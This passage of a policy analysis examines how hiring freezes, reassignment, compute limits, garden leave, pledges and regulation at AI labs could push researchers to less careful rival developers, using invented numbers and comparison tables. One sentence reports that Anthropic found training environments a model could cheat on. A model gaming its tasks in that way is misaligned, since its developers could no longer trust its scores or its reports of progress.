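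Companies outside the pacts recruited heavily from member companies. In August 2008, a senior Google executive asked Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's new chief operating officer, to hire fewer people from Google. She refused, according to iTnews' *How Facebook avoided Google's fate in talent poaching class action*. The head of Palm, which made handheld devices, also rejected a proposal from Jobs and told him it was "likely illegal". Quartz's *How Facebook helped create Silicon Valley’s talent free-for-all* describes large numbers of Google employees leaving for Facebook. In a 2007 email, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin worried less about losing staff to Facebook than about his staff all wanting to start the next Facebook.

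These people may have left Google for reasons other than the pacts. Facebook could offer pre-IPO shares, which Google no longer could, and many people might have chosen it over Apple or Intel anyway. But the episode shows that a fast-growing outsider may have no reason to join a pact whose members employ the people it wants to hire. Meta, Facebook's parent company, was again recruiting aggressively from its rivals in 2025.

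#### The legal position

In the United States, prosecutors can bring criminal charges over no-poach and wage-fixing agreements between competitors. According to the law firm WSGR, they won their first guilty verdict in a labour-market case in April 2025, for wage-fixing. In June 2025, the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a no-poach pact. However, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026), which concerned Portuguese football clubs, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that such a pact might be lawful if its object was not to restrict competition and it was necessary and proportionate to serving a legitimate public interest. No court appears to have considered whether AI safety would qualify as such an interest.

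### Exempting safety roles

A lab that freezes all research hiring also turns away people who would have made its models safer. Whether the freeze helps or harms can therefore depend on whether it exempts safety roles.

Suppose a lab would have hired 70 people to make its models more capable and 30 to work on safety. Each capability researcher adds one unit of risk at the lab or 1.5 units at an outside developer. Each safety researcher removes one unit at the lab, but only half a unit at an outside developer, where managers are less likely to listen. The leakage rate is 60% for both groups.

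| | Freeze on all research roles | Freeze with safety roles exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in risk at the restrained lab | −40 | −70 |
| Change in risk at outside developers | +54 | +63 |
| Total change in risk | +14 | −7 |

With these invented numbers, the exemption turns a harmful freeze into a slightly helpful one. Outside developers add more risk because they no longer receive 18 safety researchers, but the restrained lab keeps all 30, who do more good there. The result would be different if safety researchers had more influence at outside developers than at the lab.

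The exemption works only if the lab applies it honestly. If it gave half of the 70 capability recruits safety titles but had them do the same work, the benefit would fall from 7 units to 3.5. If it did this with all 70, the freeze would have no effect. Displacement would also fall, because these recruits would join the restrained lab instead of a rival. A low rate of displacement can therefore be a sign that a freeze isn't working.

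A lab could also weaken an exemption without meaning to. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, or finding out why it makes mistakes, can make it both safer and more useful. Managers under pressure to release a product could therefore honestly describe a good deal of capability work as safety work. Someone hired onto a real safety team might move to capability work a year later.

No study appears to have measured how often employers relabel jobs to avoid hiring limits. The Silicon Valley pacts suggest that companies can apply different rules to different kinds of staff. Evidence from the lawsuit indicated that the companies may have enforced the pacts only for technical employees, and Gibson's 2019 draft found no clear pay loss among human resources staff. A company in one of those pacts could complain when a recruiter called its employees, but outsiders would find it much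 harder to notice that a "safety engineer" was working on capabilities.

### Which restraints displace the most

The table ranks these restraints by how much research outside developers would probably gain, including the value of any know-how, for each researcher the restrained lab gives up. No one has compared these restraints at AI labs, so the ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above.

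| Rank | Restraint | Reason | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most) | Pay cap that includes existing staff | The people who leave are experienced, in demand and usually have an offer from a rival | The most sought-after staff could care enough about the mission to stay |
| 2 | Layoffs | Trained people need new jobs quickly and bring know-how with them | The lab could dismiss people whom rivals don't want, or rivals could have few vacancies |
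| 3 | Freeze on capability roles only | Rivals want the people the lab turns away, but most of them don't know its methods | Many of these people could accept safety roles at the lab |
| 4 | Freeze or headcount cap on all research roles | Some of those turned away are safety specialists, for whom rivals have fewer openings | Rivals could be expanding their safety teams |
| 5 (least) | No-poach pact | In Silicon Valley, most people who could not move within the pacts seem to have stayed where they were | Outside developers could make offers too large to refuse |

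A restraint that displaces less per person is not always safer. A freeze that exempts safety roles probably displaces more per person than one that covers all research, because it turns away only the people rivals most want, but it keeps safety researchers where they can do the most good. A no-poach pact displaces the least per person, mainly because it keeps people in their existing jobs, but for the same reason it barely slows the labs that join it.

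## Restraints that limit displacement

Displacement occurs when a restrained lab does without a researcher, an outside developer recruits that person or keeps someone who would have left, and the researcher uses the developer's chips to improve its models. A hiring freeze prevents none of these steps, but other restraints can keep researchers at the restrained lab, delay their moves, reduce the number of outside developers that can hire them, or make them less useful to the developers that still can.

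### Moving researchers to safety work

A lab can slow its capability research without sending anyone to a rival if it keeps its researchers and moves them to safety or security work. This adds no candidates to the job market, so it doesn't make hiring cheaper for rivals.

Anthropic did something similar in 2026. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

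The 150 engineers are weak evidence of how capability researchers would react. Someone who moves from product features to security for a few months is still doing engineering for the same employer. A pretraining specialist who moves indefinitely might worry about falling behind in a field that changes every few months. The transfers Anthropic announced in November are a better test because they involve more of these specialists, but it is too early to tell how many will leave.

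Whether researchers leave after a transfer probably depends on the reason for it. Reassignment may have driven some of the AlphaFold2 scientists out of Google DeepMind, but a move to safety work may appeal to the many Anthropic employees who have publicly asked for more caution. Even recruits who came for the money may not object if their salaries and shares stay the same. Researchers who enjoy capability research for its own sake are probably the most likely to leave.

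Reassignment can work even if many people quit. Suppose a lab moves 100 capability researchers to safety work, each of whom was adding one unit of risk. Under the assumptions of the earlier layoff example, each person who quits adds 1.125 units of risk elsewhere. If 20 quit, total risk still falls by 77.5 units. About 89 of the 100 would have to quit before the policy increased total risk, even if the safety work of those who stayed achieved nothing.

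This calculation assumes that the lab leaves the reassigned researchers' old posts empty. If it hires 100 new capability researchers to fill them, it has expanded its safety teams without slowing its capability work. Reassignment acts as a restraint only if the lab also caps capability roles, and Anthropic has not announced such a cap.

Shareholders have the clearest reason to object. The lab has to pay high salaries for work that brings in little revenue, and if it pauses new product features, as Anthropic did, it may also lose customers to rivals.

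### Limits on training and computing power

A lab can also keep all its staff but limit the model training they may do. Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is a mild example. The company continued small-scale internal research and development, and it plans to wait longer if its safeguards are not good enough in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

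Researchers with nothing to do may leave, but an earlier pause at Anthropic suggests that they need not be idle. In April, the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are the tasks a model practises on and the rules for scoring it. While one group rebuilt the underlying software, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic found problems in over 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that were broken or that a model could cheat on. A lab could probably fill a few weeks with such repairs, but a year-long limit would require a much larger supply of useful work.

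Limiting chips can slow a lab as much as cutting its staff. If research output depends equally on people and computing power, halving the chips available for research reduces output by 29%, the same as halving the number of researchers. But halving the chips also cuts each additional researcher's contribution by 29%. The lab then has less reason to recruit, and people who want to run large experiments have more reason to leave, as Noam Shazeer's departure from Google suggests.

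If a restrained lab buys or rents fewer chips, the supplier can also sell those chips to another developer. When chips are scarce, competitors could get most of what the lab gives up, which would let them employ more researchers. To avoid this, the lab could keep its chips and use them to serve customers or do safety research. A limit on training runs therefore causes less displacement than a limit on buying chips.

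Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. This rule restricts AI systems rather than people. Human researchers can keep working with older models, so it gives them little reason to leave. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a two-week wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The longer waits could supply much of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants, but only if companies could not make up the time elsewhere.

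Outsiders have trouble checking any of these limits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the labs have not granted evaluators full access, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator.

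Investors have not obviously punished Anthropic for slowing down. Before its shares began trading in November, the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week pause made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the pause, and the reaction to a six-week pause is a poor guide to how investors would react to a year-long one.

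### Garden leave

Garden leave, the paid period a departing employee must wait before joining a competitor, applies only to people who have worked at the lab, so it has no effect on candidates the lab turns away during a hiring freeze.

Garden leave delays displacement for researchers who do leave. Suppose 100 researchers a year leave a lab for outside developers. If each must first spend six months on garden leave, about 50 of them are away from work at any time. The outside developers therefore have about 50 fewer researchers than they otherwise would, though the gap is smaller if they find replacements. But after the first six months, researchers again join them at a rate of 100 a year.

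The delay also lets knowledge go out of date, which could reverse the result of the layoff example. If know-how loses half its value every six months, its value falls from 25% of a researcher to about 6% after a year. The outside developers then add 96 units of risk instead of 112.5. The layoffs avoid 100 units, so they become slightly beneficial.

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly AI know-how loses its value. The leading American companies are so close in capability that a rival will often have discovered a year-old technique for itself. A researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running probably stays useful for longer.

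Garden leave works best where courts will enforce it, as British courts generally do if the period is reasonable. California, where most leading American labs have their headquarters, voids contracts that prevent people from working for a competitor. A lab there could offer to pay former staff not to join competitors, but it probably could not enforce the agreement. Inventors left Michigan after non-competes became enforceable there, which suggests that some researchers would also move to escape long restrictions.

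A year of garden leave for 100 people earning $1 million each would cost the lab $100 million. Researchers would object to losing a year in such a fast-moving field, even on full pay. Some might refuse to join a lab with long garden leave, and if they stayed at outside developers instead, the policy would itself cause displacement.

### Pledges that take effect when enough developers join

A lab can pledge to restrain its hiring on the condition that enough other developers agree to do the same. Until they agree, the lab hires as usual, so a pledge that too few developers join displaces no researchers.

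The leakage formula shows how high the threshold should be. Combining it with the break-even condition, L < 1/w, gives a limit on the outside share, s:

s < ε / (η(w − 1))

As before, ε and η are the supply and demand elasticities, and w is the outside developers' average risk weight. The minimum coverage is one minus this limit, and the table lists it for η = 1.

| Average risk weight of outside developers | Minimum coverage, ε = 0.14 | Minimum coverage, ε = 0.5 |
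|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 44% | any |
| 1.5 | 72% | any |
| 2 | 86% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 75% |

If researchers are as reluctant to leave their field as inventors are, and outside developers are twice as risky as the members, the pledge should not take effect until it covers 86% of frontier researchers. It should also lapse if coverage falls below that level, which could happen quickly if a few outside developers grow fast.

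A hiring pledge that takes effect only once every company joins would prevent almost all displacement, but it might never take effect. Tech Trenches made this complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, arguing that at least one rival never would. With a threshold below 100%, a single company could no longer block the pledge, but every company would still prefer to stay out and hire more cheaply while the others hold back.

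The most prominent proposals for a coordinated slowdown concern technology and oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. But Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories request only tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. They do not pledge to slow down themselves, and their request does not concern hiring.

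Amodei's September essay goes further, but none of its three steps is a hiring limit either. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that companies could jointly limit the computing power they use for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A pledge based on these limits would displace fewer researchers than one based on headcount.

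Any such agreement between competitors could break antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat it as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would probably fail if restricting output were the agreement's sole purpose. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The firm says a court would view companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timelines. A joint hiring limit would be even riskier, because prosecutors can bring criminal charges over some agreements that suppress competition for workers.

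Amodei accepts that some coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Sam Altman has said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws before addressing safety, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He is right about measures a company takes alone, but those leave every rival free to hire.

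### Rules for every developer in a country

A law can bind companies that would never join a pledge, which is Amodei's reason for calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow development. Companies obeying a law would also have less to fear from antitrust prosecutors than companies making an agreement.

Under Amodei's proposals, authorities could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to society were unacceptable. The rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so a researcher who left one such American lab because of them would face the same rules at another.

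The law could still displace researchers to companies too small or too far behind for it to cover. The American Conservative objects that heavy regulation would crush new companies and protect incumbents such as Anthropic. Lawmakers could answer this by exempting small developers, but under a hiring limit, startups could then recruit the people whom large labs turned away. If the exemption depended on the capability of a company's models, the law would at least cover a startup once it caught up.

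Hiring abroad is the other gap. American multinationals expanded their foreign offices when they could not get enough visas, so a hiring limit would have to count a company's researchers worldwide. Foreign developers could still recruit, but most researchers are more willing to change employers than countries. A national law should therefore displace fewer people than a voluntary agreement with the same coverage, if the companies outside that agreement are nearby.

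Politics is a bigger obstacle to these restraints than design. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei concedes that passing laws takes time and wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

An international agreement would close most of the remaining gap, but it would be harder still. AP reports that Amodei considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible global deal. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be more difficult, and a limit on the speed at which AI improves itself more difficult again. A worldwide limit on hiring would presumably be at least as difficult, since governments would have to count researchers inside each other's companies.

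### A counterpart to the carbon border adjustment

To limit displacement, governments can attach conditions to things AI developers need, such as chips, access to leading models, and customers. A carbon border adjustment makes importers pay for emissions abroad, but governments can't similarly charge AI developers for the researchers they hire abroad.

These conditions would reduce the danger from each displaced researcher more than they would reduce the number of moves. Suppose a restraint covers half the field, the supply elasticity is 0.14 and the outside developers have a risk weight of 2. The leakage rate is 78%, and the outside developers add 156 units of risk for every 100 avoided. If a chip shortage made those developers half as responsive to lower pay, so that η fell to 0.5, and cut each newcomer's contribution to 40% of its previous level, the leakage rate would fall to 64% and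 the added risk to 51 units. Restraint would then reduce total risk instead of increasing it, mostly because each newcomer would contribute less.

#### Chips

The United States already limits the advanced chips that China can buy. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. If Anthropic is right about talent, more researchers can partly make up for missing chips, and the 40% in the example may be too low. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has an interest in tighter controls. Amodei backs three American bills on the subject, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

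Under a carbon border adjustment, a foreign steelmaker can lower its charge by emitting less. Existing chip export controls reduce what displaced researchers can do, but they don't give Chinese employers a similar reason to be careful, because a developer can't get more chips by testing its models more thoroughly. A closer counterpart to the border adjustment would allow chip sales to any developer that accepted outside evaluators and the same limits as restrained labs.

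Chip controls aimed at China also do not affect Meta and xAI, the outside developers likely to gain most of the displaced researchers, because they buy their chips in the United States. To cover them, the government could require a safety licence for large chip orders or large training runs, which would amount to domestic regulation.

#### Models and markets

Leading models are useful research tools, so a company could refuse to sell access to developers that don't meet certain standards. Stronger protection against distillation would support this policy. But the policy would work only if all the leading companies refused the same customers, which might raise antitrust problems again. Outside developers could also use open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

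Controlling access to customers may be more effective. A government could require every model sold in its market to pass the same tests, wherever its developer is based. This would influence companies that need American or European customers, but a developer that gives its models away has fewer sales to lose. The rule would also be hard to enforce for open-weight models, because a company can download one in minutes without it passing through customs.

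Conditions of this kind invite retaliation. The Decoder describes an essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies share supply chains and deny their adversaries access. Alberto reports that after Amodei's September essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to hold back China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Rules that any developer could satisfy would be easier to defend than a ban on one country, though Beijing might doubt that outside inspectors cared only about safety.

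In models, border adjustments reduce carbon leakage only modestly. No comparable estimate exists for AI, and the carbon results are a poor guide to it because chips limit AI research directly.

### Controls on people

Governments can also restrict where people work. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred Americans without a licence from helping factories in China develop or make certain advanced chips. The rule applies to citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

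An equivalent rule for AI might bar the same people from doing frontier research for developers that refuse safety testing. It could prevent a researcher in California from joining ByteDance's office in San Jose. But it would not stop a Chinese citizen on a work visa from going home and taking a job there, and Chinese citizens are most likely to move to a Chinese lab.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such limits may keep people at Chinese developers who would otherwise have joined Western ones. They reduce the pool of candidates for Western labs that restrain hiring, but they also make it harder for safety researchers in the two countries to meet and learn from each other.

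These controls do a lot of harm for the amount of displacement they prevent. A freeze at one American lab might cause only three or four extra moves to China for every 100 researchers the lab did not hire. To stop some of these moves, the government would have to restrict the careers of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Some foreign researchers might refuse permanent residence to avoid the rule, or decide not to come to the United States. Those who stayed in China would work for the developers the rule was meant to weaken.

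Retaliation could do more damage than the original moves. American labs employ so many Chinese researchers that they would lose a large part of their staff if Beijing successfully pressed its citizens to return. A domestic ban on joining less careful American companies would address a larger share of displacement. But it would be a government-imposed non-compete, which would be difficult to reconcile with California's long-standing protection of workers' freedom to change jobs.

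### Jobs outside AI development

Governments and charities could offer researchers better alternatives instead of blocking moves to outside developers. Universities, government institutes, evaluation organisations and safety nonprofits could employ people whom restrained labs don't hire.

If the leakage rate is 78% and these employers hire 30 of every 100 researchers the labs give up, outside developers can recruit only from the other 70, and they gain 55 researchers instead of 78. At $1 million per person, the programme costs $30 million a year and prevents 23 displacements, or about $1.3 million each. The cost per displacement is more than $1 million because some of the people hired would have left frontier research anyway. If the leakage rate were 10%, the programme would prevent only three displacements, at $10 million each. The programme is therefore the best value when leakage is high,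 which is when a restrained lab most needs it.

Other employers must compete with frontier labs on more than pay, and few universities can match the labs' computing power or access to the best models. Independent evaluators may have an advantage, because Amodei's plan would give them offices, company laptops and access to unreleased systems. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is worth an average of $200 million a year, which would pay 200 people $1 million each if it all went on salaries. But evaluators who depend on a lab's money may hesitate to criticise it, so public funding would be better for oversight.

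Outside jobs could also draw people from the restrained labs' own safety teams, whose members are the best qualified for them. The programme would then move safety researchers around without adding to their number. Employers could reduce this risk by recruiting capability researchers in particular and giving them time to retrain. Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying such high salaries, especially if the labs that benefited from the restraint contributed nothing. A levy on frontier developers could cover the cost, though it would be easier to collect under a law than under a voluntary agreement.

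### Comparing the designs

Nobody has tried most of these designs as a way to limit displacement, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence and calculations above.

| Design | Displacement | Main cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassignment to safety work, with a cap on capability roles | Low unless most of the reassigned staff quit | Salaries for work that earns little revenue | High: one lab can act alone |
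| Limit on training runs | Low for weeks or months, and higher if researchers become idle | Later releases and possible loss of customers | High for short pauses, but hard for outsiders to check |
| Limit on buying chips | Low for researchers at first, but rivals may get the chips | Less capacity for products as well as research | Moderate |
| Garden leave | Delayed for staff who leave; unchanged for candidates the lab turns away | Up to a year's pay for each person who leaves | Moderate in Britain, very low in California |
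| Hiring pledge with a coverage threshold | None until the pledge takes effect, then moderate or low if the threshold is high | Legal risk, and no benefit if too few join | Low without government support |
| National limit on hiring | Low to moderate, mostly to exempt startups and foreign developers | Burdens on companies and enforcement costs | Low while the president opposes a slowdown |
| Conditions on chips, models or markets | Slightly lower, and each displaced researcher does less harm | Lost trade and possible retaliation | Moderate for chips, low for open-weight models |
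| Controls on where people may work | Slightly lower | Loss of liberty, fewer immigrants and possible retaliation | Low, though the 2022 chip rule is a precedent |
| Jobs outside AI development | Lower in proportion to the number of people hired | About $1.3 million a year per displacement prevented, if leakage is 78% | Moderate: needs a funder and access to computing power |
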